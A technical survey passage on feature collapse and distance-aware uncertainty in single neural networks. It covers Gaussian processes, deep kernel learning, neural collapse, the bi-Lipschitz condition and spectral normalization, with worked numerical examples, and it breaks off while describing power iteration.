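# Feature collapse and distance-aware uncertainty in single neural networks

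## Uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs in a single network

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable weights, which training fits to labelled examples. For any input, it returns one probability per class, and its confidence is the largest of these. The probabilities always add up to one, so a network with one class for cats and one for dogs splits all of its probability between the two even when a photograph shows a bridge. Nothing in ordinary training ties the confidence to how closely the photograph resembles the training photographs.

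Distance-aware uncertainty estimates are meant to rise as an input moves away from the training data. A hospital system could then pass an unusual scan to a doctor instead of returning a confident diagnosis. One obstacle is feature collapse, in which a network can give an unfamiliar input the same internal representation as familiar ones.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use two examples to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Even with complete knowledge of a coin, for example, the odds of heads or tails on a flip are still 50:50. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data or knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. A reader who doesn't know Swahili may also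 put the odds at 50:50 that "kichwa" means "head" rather than "tail", but could find the answer in a dictionary.

A single probability cannot show whether uncertainty is aleatoric (due to noise in the data) or epistemic (due to the model's lack of knowledge), since either can lead to a prediction of 50%. The distinction matters when a team chooses which examples to label. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out that choosing by total uncertainty directs much of the labelling effort to inputs with irreducible noise. Which uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is available, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. When the available measurements and the model are fixed, though,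 uncertainty about an unfamiliar input is largely epistemic, so a useful warning has to detect epistemic uncertainty.

### Why confidence can grow with distance from the data

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier as two functions applied in sequence. The feature extractor h consists of every layer except the last and turns an input x into a feature vector h(x). The output layer g turns this vector into one score per class. In an ordinary classifier, g is linear, so each class has its own weight vector and its score is the inner product of that vector with h(x). The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes.

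An example with a single feature z shows where this goes wrong. Suppose two equally common classes, A and B, are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means z = −1 and z = +1. If B's score is z and A's score is −z, softmax gives B the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). This is 50% at the decision boundary (z = 0), 88% at the centre of B's training data (z = 1), and 99.8% at z = 3. Almost no training points lie beyond z = 5, yet at z = 10 the probability is within about two billionths of 1.

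The fitted formula gives the exact probability of B for these two bell curves, provided that every input comes from A or B. At z = 10 that assumption is in doubt, and the formula does not account for this. Its confidence depends on the gap between the scores, which measures how far a point lies from the decision boundary. As Liu and colleagues observe, it does not depend on distance from the training data.

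Deeper networks have the same problem. Most use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-rising score pulls away from the rest and softmax drives its probability towards 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no region gives two classes identical slopes.

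Rescaling the scores afterwards does not help. In the example above, dividing them by 5 lowers the probability at z = 10 to 98%, but the probability at z = 50 is then as high as it originally was at z = 10. The division also lowers the probability at z = 1 to 60%. Changing the model can help. For example, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score exceeds the others far from the data.

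The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. Early experiments on images were still discouraging. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a small classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

### A model whose uncertainty grows with distance

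A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. With a distance-based kernel, values at nearby inputs are nearly the same and values at distant inputs are nearly independent, so an observation reduces uncertainty mainly at nearby inputs.

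One training point is enough to see the effect. Take the kernel k(d) = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs, and let the observation carry noise with variance 0.01. Before any data, the variance of the function is 1 everywhere. The general formula, which Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) set out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, reduces in this case to

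variance at distance d = 1 − k(d)² / (1 + 0.01).

At the training point, k is 1 and the variance is about 0.01, roughly the noise. At distance 1, the kernel is 0.61 and the variance is 0.64. At distance 3, the kernel is 0.011 and the variance is 0.9999, so the observation provides almost no information about the function there. The variance formula uses the positions of the inputs but not the observed value, which makes this variance a measure of epistemic uncertainty, with the noise accounted for separately.

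Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware when some summary of its prediction, such as this variance, is a monotonic function of the distance between the input and the training data. A GP with a distance-based kernel meets this definition, but exact computation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training point, so doubling the data multiplies the work by about eight. The usual kernels also generalize poorly on high-dimensional inputs such as raw images, where pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar the content is.

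The natural compromise is to let a network compute the features and apply the GP to those, as Liu and colleagues do in their method SNGP. The distance d in the formula is then the distance between feature vectors. If h gives an input nearly the same features as a familiar one, d is near zero and the variance is near 0.01, even though the input is novel.

### Ensembles and dropout, and what they cost

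The methods in this report have two standard alternatives, both of which compare several predictions for the same input. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design but different random starting weights. It averages their predictions and uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. One common measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction (its spread over the classes, in bits) minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks assign 99% probability to opposite classes, the averaged prediction is 50:50 with an entropy of 1 bit, while each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The difference of 0.92 bits counts as epistemic uncertainty. If both networks predict 50:50, the difference is zero and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

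Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the hidden units at each training step. Leaving it on at prediction time makes each pass through the network slightly different, and the variation between the passes' predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but add that their advantage narrows once the individual members have well-calibrated probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout generally does worse on shifted data and tends to understate epistemic uncertainty far from the training set. Both methods can also be too demanding for a phone or a system that must respond in real time. An ensemble of five, a common size, needs five times the training, storage and forward passes of a single network. Dropout needs only one training run, but each prediction still takes one forward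 pass per dropout sample.

Making several predictions does not help if they are all wrong in the same way, as Liu and colleagues stress. If five versions of the one-feature classifier above replace the 2 in the exponent with values between 1.8 and 2.2, all five give B a probability above 99.999% at z = 10, so their measured disagreement is almost zero. Ensembles work far from the data only where their members extrapolate differently.

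Both considerations led researchers to deterministic uncertainty methods, which estimate uncertainty from one network with fixed weights in a single forward pass.

### Two tests and two measures

Claims about these methods rest mainly on two kinds of test. The first is detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. A typical experiment trains a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, then tests it on a mix of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. A good uncertainty score is higher for the house numbers. The second test checks whether the score is higher for the model's errors than for its correct answers, especially on shifted data, such as CIFAR-10 images with added blur or fog. Every input in this second test still belongs to one of the ten classes.

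The usual measure for both tests is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The positives are the OOD inputs in the first test and the errors in the second. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

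AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a score can have a high AUROC even when its values are misleading. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment with random noise, the average confidence on noise was 91%. Confidence still distinguished noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually higher on real digits.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the confidence values themselves are right. It is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To estimate it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the two within each bin. If a network is 90% confident on each of a hundred images and gets 70 of them right, the gap in that bin is 0.2. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A low ECE also doesn't prove that a model is useful. With ten equally common classes, a predictor that ignores its input and gives each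 class 10% has an ECE of zero, and its AUROC for errors is 0.5.

Success at one of the two tests does not imply success at the other. A score that is 1 for every house number and 0 for every animal or vehicle, sharp or blurred, has a perfect AUROC for OOD detection, but it cannot be used to tell which blurred photographs the network gets wrong. The one-feature classifier has the opposite problem. Its errors cluster around z = 0, where its confidence is lowest, so no score could rank its errors on familiar data better, yet it gives the highest confidence of all to an unfamiliar input at z = 10.

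Real systems also show this difference between detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper text. Its confidence separated correct from incorrect labels on such text with an AUROC of 0.96, but separated newspaper words from weblog words with an AUROC of only 0.61. The lower figure is not necessarily a defect, because weblog English is close to newspaper English and a confident label on a weblog word may well be correct. The two tasks require different scores for some inputs. For example, a blurred photograph that the network still classifies correctly should score high for novelty and low for likely error.

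*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) reports that, across classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between how well a model ranks its errors on familiar classes and how well it detects unseen classes is only 0.4 to 0.5. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that in most applications, failures should be expected from input changes that leave the label intact as well as from new classes. Good results on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection alone therefore don't show that a method can detect these other failures.

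Researchers hold four views on how to handle unfamiliar inputs in a single network. Some preserve distances inside the network and add a distance-aware output layer, others measure the density of the features after training, and a third group preserves information about the input by other means. A fourth group advises against relying on feature distance in one network at all.

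## How feature collapse arises and what it hides

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps distinct inputs, particularly novel ones, to the same region of feature space as familiar training data. The term comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which presents a classifier that measures uncertainty as the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre. This distance is useful only if the features of unfamiliar inputs differ from those of the training data.

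### What follows when two inputs share features

Any uncertainty estimate computed from the features has the form u(x) = U(h(x)), where h is the feature extractor and U is some function. The consequence of collapse then takes one line to prove:

if h(x) = h(x′), then u(x) = U(h(x)) = U(h(x′)) = u(x′).

The proof holds for every choice of U, including softmax confidence, the variance of a GP, the distance to a class centre, and a probability density fitted to the features after training, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses as its measure of epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of output layers on one shared extractor can't restore a difference that h has removed, since all its members receive the same features for both inputs. An ensemble of whole networks can do better because each has its own extractor, and the two inputs would need to have equal features in every one to be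 indistinguishable. For a GP, nearly equal features have almost the same effect as equal ones, by the variance formula in the previous section.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x1, x2) and the extractor is h(x1, x2) = x1. The training points are (−1, 0), from class A, and (1, 0), from class B. The novel input (1, 100) is 100 units from the nearest training point, but its feature is 1, the same as that of (1, 0). A GP on the features gives it a variance of about 0.01, while the same GP on the raw inputs gives it a variance of 1. The classifier also assigns it to class B with the same confidence as (1, 0).

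Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. As long as every test input has x2 near 0, this extractor is as accurate as one that keeps both numbers. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore reject the likelihood of familiar test data as a way to compare methods that may suffer from collapse.

Whether the model should flag (1, 100) as unusual also depends on what the numbers mean. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) discuss a similar input, (1, 1000). If the two numbers are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know that the second is abnormal. If the second number is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it. The training data look the same in both cases, so something other than the data has to determine which changes matter.

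### Labels give no reason to keep the rest of the input

In the 2020 example, x1 and x2 each follow a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of x1, occasionally flipped at random. The best possible classifier uses x1 alone. Any dependence of the class scores on x2 adds noise, so training tends to remove it.

Strictly speaking, this argument applies to the scores, not the features. An extractor could keep x2 as a second feature, and the classifier would be just as accurate if the output layer gave that feature zero weight. The extractor can therefore discard x2 and still fit the labels, but it doesn't have to. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) describes the general pattern: a classifier can do well on its training distribution by exploiting a few correlations and discarding much of the input, and its features may then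 not reflect a shift in the data.

In the two-point example, whether the feature collapses can depend on details of training. Suppose the feature is w1·x1 + w2·x2, with adjustable weights w1 and w2. Since x2 is 0 at both training points, the loss doesn't depend on w2, and plain gradient descent leaves w2 at its random starting value. If that value is 0.05, the feature of (1, 100) is 5 units away from that of (1, 0), and a distance-based score would identify (1, 100) as novel. But many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Nothing counteracts this for w2, so it goes to zero and the novel point collapses onto the familiar one.

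Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, make a stronger claim about training sets in which every image comes from one domain, such as X-rays. Whatever marks an image as an X-ray is then constant across the training set and cannot help to predict the label. They model training as the minimization of

I(x; z) − β·I(z; y),

where z is the feature vector, y is the label, and the mutual information I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term charges for everything that the features retain about the input, and the second rewards whatever helps with the label. Information about the domain adds to the cost and earns nothing, so they prove that the optimal features contain none of it.

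The conclusion depends heavily on that first term. Ordinary classifiers minimize a loss on the labels, with no explicit penalty for retaining information, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. Their experiments suggest that some information is lost. Using DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, they measured how far test images lay from their nearest training images in feature space. Across ten narrow datasets, including colon tissue, leaf diseases and satellite photographs, this distance detected images from other domains with an average AUROC of 0.996. Fine-tuning the model on each dataset's labels lowered that average to 0.910, but improved the detection of unseen classes within the same domain from 0.65 to 0.76.

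Both cases use the same starting model and type of score, so this is fairly clean evidence that training on labels can remove useful distances. Still, 0.910 is well above the 0.5 that complete collapse would produce. Yang and colleagues also note that they did not measure the information in the features directly. Some of it may survive in a form that the detector uses poorly.

### Fewer dimensions than the input

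A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A Wide ResNet, the image network in many of these experiments, reduces them to 640 features. Such a reduction cannot preserve all distances exactly. For example, three points can be equally far from one another in a plane, but not on a line.

In the two-point example, too, changing the feature only changes which inputs collapse. Replacing the feature x1 with x1 + x2 moves the novel input (1, 100) to 101, far from the training data. But the input (−99, 100) now has the feature 1, the same as (1, 0).

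Large networks have the same limitation. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from the surface of a sphere in n + 1 dimensions to n numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same value. Standard image networks are continuous, and a 3,072-dimensional input space contains many spheres that span 641 dimensions. A network with 640 features therefore gives identical features to at least one pair of opposite inputs on each of these spheres.

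The theorem doesn't guarantee that either input looks like a photograph. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and 640 features may be enough to distinguish them. The risk of collapse grows as the number of features falls. GPDNN, an earlier combination of a network and a GP, reduced the features to 25 dimensions, and van Amersfoort and colleagues criticize it for this. Their own method, DUE, omits that step, though they concede that other downsampling operations in their network still lack a guarantee against collapse.

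### The log-determinant in deep kernel learning

In deep kernel learning, a network computes the features, a GP makes predictions from them, and training adjusts both together. The usual objective is the log marginal likelihood, the log of the probability that the model assigns to the observed targets y when it averages over all the functions the GP allows:

log p(y) = −½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant.

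Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the features of every pair of training points, σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix, and the bars denote the determinant. The first term is the complexity penalty and the second is the data fit.

With two training points, K has 1s on its diagonal and the kernel value k elsewhere, so the determinant of K + σ²I is (1 + σ²)² − k². For σ² = 0.01, its logarithm is about 0.02 when the features are far apart (k = 0) and about −3.2 when k = 0.99, which corresponds to a feature distance of 0.14. Moving the points this close together therefore raises the first term of the objective by about 1.6. Deep kernel learning can move the points by training the network, whereas an ordinary GP has fixed inputs and training can adjust only a few kernel settings.

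The data-fit term limits this when the targets differ. If both targets are 1, raising k from 0 to 0.99 also improves the data fit, from −0.99 to −0.50, and the objective rises by about 2.1. If the targets are 1 and −1, the same change lowers the data fit from −0.99 to −50 and the objective by about 47. At this noise level, training would merge points with the same target and keep points with opposite targets apart.

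Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that the complexity penalty nevertheless dominates. Nearly all kernels have an adjustable overall scale. Ober et al. prove that when training sets this scale and the noise to their best values, the data-fit term equals −N/2 for N training points, whatever the rest of the kernel looks like. Any difference in the training objective between two such models therefore comes from the complexity penalty, which a flexible network can reduce by making all the training points highly correlated.

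They observed this in a regression problem with one input variable and 200 points. In five training runs, the data-fit term settled near −100, as the theorem predicts. In the fit they plotted, the kernel correlation was close to 1 everywhere, even between distant inputs. The fitted curve was jagged, and the model overfitted more than the same network trained without a GP. Fits with less correlation had a lower marginal likelihood.

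Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), who introduced deep kernel learning, dispute this explanation in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. They point out that the best value of the scale depends on the targets and on the other kernel settings, so the complexity penalty still depends on the data fit. The two-point example supports this. With the scale at its best value, raising k from 0 to 0.99 changes the penalty from 0 to −2.3 when the targets are equal, but to +2.3 when they are opposite. They add that the original argument would also imply that ordinary GPs learn nearly straight lines, which GPs don't do in practice.

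This reply undermines the general claim that training must correlate all the points, but it does not account for the regression experiment, in which the points did become highly correlated. Ober and colleagues had limited their claim to kernels with many adjustable parameters, and their network had several thousand weights it could use to fit the targets despite the high correlations.

The severity of the problem also depends on the training procedure. When Ober and colleagues predicted ages from photographs of faces, raising the number of images per training step from 100 to 200 improved the training objective but lowered the average log-likelihood on test images from −4.7 to −10.4. They think smaller batches did better because the noise in each step limits overfitting. In the regression problem, averaging over many sampled settings of the network's weights removed the overfitting and gave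 wide uncertainty outside the data, but this requires many forward passes.

### From training points to unfamiliar ones

Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) extend this argument to novel inputs, stating that without constraints, the objective pushes far-away inputs onto the features of training points. In their informal proof, if two data points have the same features, two rows of K are identical and its determinant is zero. As the learned noise also approaches zero, the log-determinant tends to minus infinity and the objective grows without bound, though a real network's limited capacity prevents this.

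The proof treats the kernel's scale as fixed, so the objection by Wilson and colleagues applies here too. The conclusion still holds for two training points with the same target, but the calculation above gives the opposite result for two points with opposite targets.

A larger gap is that the objective does not depend on novel inputs, because every entry of K compares two training points. The extractors x1 and x1 + x2 agree at both training points of the running example, so they have the same log-determinant, data fit and marginal likelihood. Yet the first extractor collapses the novel input (1, 100), giving it a GP variance of 0.01, while the second gives it a variance of 1.

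The conclusion about far-away inputs also rests on the assumption that when a network squeezes its training points together, it squeezes other inputs onto them. This is plausible because the same weights process every input. If a layer cancels some direction of variation for all inputs, novel inputs lose it too. But experiments are needed to check whether a particular network does this.

### Neural collapse and feature collapse

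Feature collapse also differs from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They observed it in classifiers trained well beyond the point of zero training errors. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean. The class means spread out at equal angles, the weights of the output layer align with them, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

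Neural collapse concerns training examples that share a class, while feature collapse concerns any distinct inputs, chiefly novel ones. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) calls the two closely related but distinct. Each can occur without the other. If the training points in the running example had many different values of x1, the extractor x1 would keep them apart but still map (1, 100) and (1, 0) to the same point. Conversely, a network can map every training cat to one point and an unfamiliar animal to a different one.

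Neural collapse could still lead to feature collapse. To give all its training images of cats nearly the same features, a network has to remove differences in pose, lighting, fur and background. If an unfamiliar animal differs from cats mainly in those respects, its features end up close to theirs too. Jimenez and Katzfuss illustrate this with a mouse shown to a network trained on dogs and cats. The mouse is far from the cats in earlier layers, but the difference has nearly vanished by the last layer of the extractor. Their method looks for a layer before this happens. It computes the variance within classes as a share of the total variance and treats a share below 0.2 as a sign of feature collapse. Because the share is computed from familiar classes, it is only indirect evidence of whether an unfamiliar input, such as the mouse, is still distinct at that layer.

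The effect may not be general. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed neural collapse on its training images but not on test images. If new pictures of familiar classes don't converge to the class means, pictures of new classes need not either. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) proves that under neural collapse with weight decay, inputs from out-of-distribution classes move towards the origin of feature space, where a distance-based score could detect them. However, the proof counts a class as out-of-distribution only if the network's average output for it is uniform, so it doesn't cover a new animal that the network confidently labels as a cat, which is the case that matters most here.

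Tight clusters might help detect novel inputs. If a class's standard deviation shrinks to a tenth while a novel input stays the same distance from the class mean, the input is ten times as many standard deviations away. The outcome depends on whether novel inputs also move inward.

Experiments have not settled whether neural collapse harms OOD detection. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an added penalty that pulls features towards their class means. The average AUROC for OOD detection fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The difference is small, and part of the detector had already been trained on house numbers from SVHN, one of the three OOD test sets. Accounts of earlier work by Haas and colleagues also conflict. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), they found that features close to neural collapse make OOD inputs harder to separate. Ray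 credits them with showing that rescaling feature vectors to length 1 causes neural collapse early and improves OOD detection.

### Collapse in trained networks

Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) give the plainest demonstration. They trained a classifier on two round clusters of points in a plane, one per class, and then passed a regular grid of other points through it. An unconstrained network flattened the whole grid onto a line, and one grid point from an empty part of the plane landed on top of the training data. A network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and a limit on the size of its weights kept the points in roughly their original arrangement. The unconstrained network's result shows that unfamiliar inputs can collapse, which the log-determinant argument alone does not show.

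They then trained two kinds of deep kernel model on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the models' uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers. SV-DKL approximates the GP with a fixed grid of reference points in feature space, while GPDNN learns their positions during training. Each model used either VGG-19, which has no residual connections, or a Wide ResNet with spectral normalization as its feature extractor. Spectral normalization limits how far each layer can stretch distances and, together with residual connections, is meant to keep distances from shrinking too far.

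| Model | Extractor | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | VGG-19 | 0.498 | 93.6% |
| SV-DKL | Wide ResNet with spectral normalization | 0.959 | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | VGG-19 | 0.876 | 93.7% |
| GPDNN | Wide ResNet with spectral normalization | 0.958 | 95.6% |

With VGG-19, SV-DKL classified almost 94% of the familiar images correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal that its uncertainty was no better than chance at picking out house numbers.

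Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the low scores to feature collapse and the improvement to the constraint on the extractor, but the scores alone don't establish either cause. Collapse would push the AUROC towards 0.5, and so could a badly fitted output layer. GPDNN reached 0.876 with the same VGG-19 design. Each model trained its own copy of the extractor, so the features may have differed, or the GP approximation may have lowered the scores. Measuring the distances between the features of house numbers and those of training images would help distinguish these explanations.

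The architecture changed along with the constraint. VGG-19 and a Wide ResNet differ in depth, width and residual connections, any of which could affect the features. In the same paper, an ordinary Wide ResNet with a softmax output and no spectral normalization had an AUROC of 0.932 on this test, well above GPDNN with VGG-19 and only 0.026 below GPDNN with the constrained network. The comparison does not include the same GP trained on a Wide ResNet without spectral normalization, so it cannot isolate the effect of the constraint.

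## Keeping distances intact inside the network

One response to feature collapse is to build a network that keeps distant inputs apart up to its last layer. Liu and colleagues at Google do this in SNGP, and Joost van Amersfoort, Yarin Gal and colleagues at Oxford do it in DUQ, a 2020 classifier that measures the distance to the nearest class centre, and in its successor, DUE. Both groups hold that uncertainty should rise with an input's distance from the training data. They conclude that the feature extractor must make distances between features correspond to distances between inputs, and that the output layer must turn those feature distances into uncertainty.

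### A game against nature

Liu and colleagues derive this view from a worst-case argument. One of their examples is a chatbot for weather questions, whose users may ask about anything. The training data show what the bot should predict for weather questions but not for others. Liu and colleagues therefore treat nature as an opponent that can choose the correct answers outside the training domain, and look for the minimax forecast, which has the smallest expected loss against nature's worst choice.

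They measure the loss with a strictly proper scoring rule, whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). With ten classes, a uniform forecast scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9 whichever class is correct. A forecast of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others scores 1.81 if one of the others is correct. Any forecast that isn't uniform gives some class less than 10%, and its score exceeds 0.9 when that class is correct. The uniform forecast is therefore the best choice when nothing is known.

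Combining the two regions gives their formula:

forecast = w × (learned prediction) + (1 − w) × (uniform forecast),

where w is the probability that the input belongs to the training domain. Liu and colleagues show that the result holds for a whole family of scoring rules, which includes the Brier score and the usual log loss.

Their proof treats the two regions separately, so it establishes the formula only where w is 1 or 0. For values in between, the formula is reasonable but not strictly minimax. Suppose there are two classes, w is 0.8 and the learned prediction is 95%. The formula then gives 86%. In the worst case, the remaining 0.2 goes entirely to the other class, which makes the true probability 76%. A forecast of 76% has a worst-case expected Brier score of 0.365, compared with 0.385 for the formula's 86%. With either forecast, confidence should fall as w falls, and the rest of the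 argument depends only on that.

The hostile opponent is a stronger assumption. Liu and colleagues accept that it doesn't always fit. If a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a picture of a pickup truck, which is not one of its ten classes, "truck" is still a sensible answer, but a uniform forecast gives it no more probability than any other class. They think the assumption suits tasks such as cancer prognosis, where an unfamiliar case might be a cancer that needs completely different treatment.

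### From domain membership to distance

The minimax formula contains w but no distance. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can estimate w only if it can measure well how far an input lies from the training data. They add that this distance has to reflect meaning. For sentences, it should measure semantic similarity, not the number of words or letters that differ.

This step is plausible, but the proof does not include it. By Bayes' rule, w depends on how common familiar inputs are at a given point relative to unfamiliar ones. Distance is only a rough guide to w when one class is tightly clustered and another is widely spread, because an input 5 units from the class centre may be very unusual for the first class but is ordinary for the second.

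The formal definition of distance awareness has a more specific problem, because it requires uncertainty to depend on the average distance from the input to the training data. Suppose the training data form two equal clusters on a line, at −10 and 10. The point 10 lies on the data, and its average distance is (0 + 20)/2 = 10. The point 0 lies in the middle of the gap, but its average distance is also 10, so a model that meets the definition must assign the same uncertainty to both points.

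*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of the same work, averages the squared distances instead. The average is 200 at the point 10 and 100 at the point 0, so a model whose uncertainty increases with it would have lower uncertainty in the gap than on the data. The average squared distance equals the squared distance to the centre of the data plus a constant, so it is smallest at the centre, which can easily be empty when the data form several clusters.

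The introduction's GP, with its single training point, meets the definition. With two training points, at −10 and 10, the same GP has a variance of about 0.01 at the point 10 and 1 at the point 0, which the definition rules out. These variances are sensible, so the definition is at fault. This doesn't affect how SNGP works, because the method never computes an average distance.

*Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) instead measures distance to the nearest reference point in the training data. This distance is 0 at the point 10 and 10 at the point 0, as it should be. But the variance of a GP depends on more than the nearest distance. With training points at −1 and 1, the inputs 0 and 2 are both 1 unit from the nearest training point, but the variance is 0.36 at 0 and 0.63 at 2, because both observations carry information about the value at 0. A GP is distance-aware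 only in the looser sense that its uncertainty is low near training points and rises towards empty regions.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

For the features to carry distances over from the inputs, both groups ask the extractor h to be bi-Lipschitz. This means that there are two positive constants, L1 and L2, such that for every two inputs x and x′, a distance d(x, x′) apart,

L1 × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L2 × d(x, x′).

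The lower bound rules out feature collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features. In the running example with inputs (x1, x2), the extractor h(x1, x2) = x1 gives (1, 0) and (1, 100) the same feature, so no positive L1 satisfies the lower bound. An extractor with features x1 and 0.05·x2 satisfies both bounds with L1 = 0.05 and L2 = 1, and it places the novel input 5 units from the familiar one. The upper bound stops small input changes from moving the features far. Without it, a little noise could make a familiar photograph look novel. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call these two properties sensitivity and smoothness.

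Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together give the features a meaningful geometry, in which noise has little effect and important changes remain visible. But each bound depends only on the size of a change. Shifting a finely striped picture by the width of one stripe changes almost every pixel but nothing that matters to a viewer, while a small tumour changes only a few pixels of a scan. If d is the distance between pixel values, the lower bound guarantees more separation between the original and shifted stripes than between scans with and without the tumour. The definition requires a distance that reflects meaning, but the training methods below control the Euclidean distance between the network's input vectors.

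### A penalty on the gradient

DUQ encourages both properties with a two-sided gradient penalty. The gradient of an output f with respect to the input points in the direction in which f changes fastest, and its length is the rate of change in that direction. At each training input, the method adds to the loss a term of the form

λ × (‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)²,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A long gradient means that f is very sensitive to small changes in the input, and a short one means that f hardly responds to any change. The penalty is two-sided because it discourages both.

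The length of a single gradient doesn't show whether f responds in every direction. For example, the extractor h(x1, x2) = x1 has the gradient (1, 0) everywhere. This gradient has length 1, so the penalty is zero, yet h maps both (1, 100) and (1, 0) to 1.

The penalty also has practical drawbacks. It applies only at the training inputs, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found that its effect and the stability of training depend on the choice of λ. In the conference paper, Liu and colleagues object that in a network with residual connections, a gradient length of 1 can push the learned part of a block towards zero. The block then preserves distances only by passing its input on unchanged, without computing anything. They later reported unstable training in deep residual networks and signs that the penalty restricts the model too much on harder tasks. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, which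 has 100 classes, DUQ classified 78.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network. DUQ also has a different output layer, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

### Spectral normalization

SNGP and DUE use spectral normalization instead. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) developed it to stabilize the training of image generators that learn by competing against a second network.

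Most of a layer's work consists of multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. The largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm, is the greatest factor by which this multiplication can stretch any vector. ReLU units never increase distances, so the spectral norm also limits how far the layer as a whole can stretch them. Computing it exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method estimates it by power iteration:

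1. Give each weight matrix a random vector u at the start of training.
2. At each training step, compute v = Wᵀu and rescale v to length 1, then compute u = Wv and rescale u to length 1.
3. Estimate the spectral norm as σ = uᵀWv.
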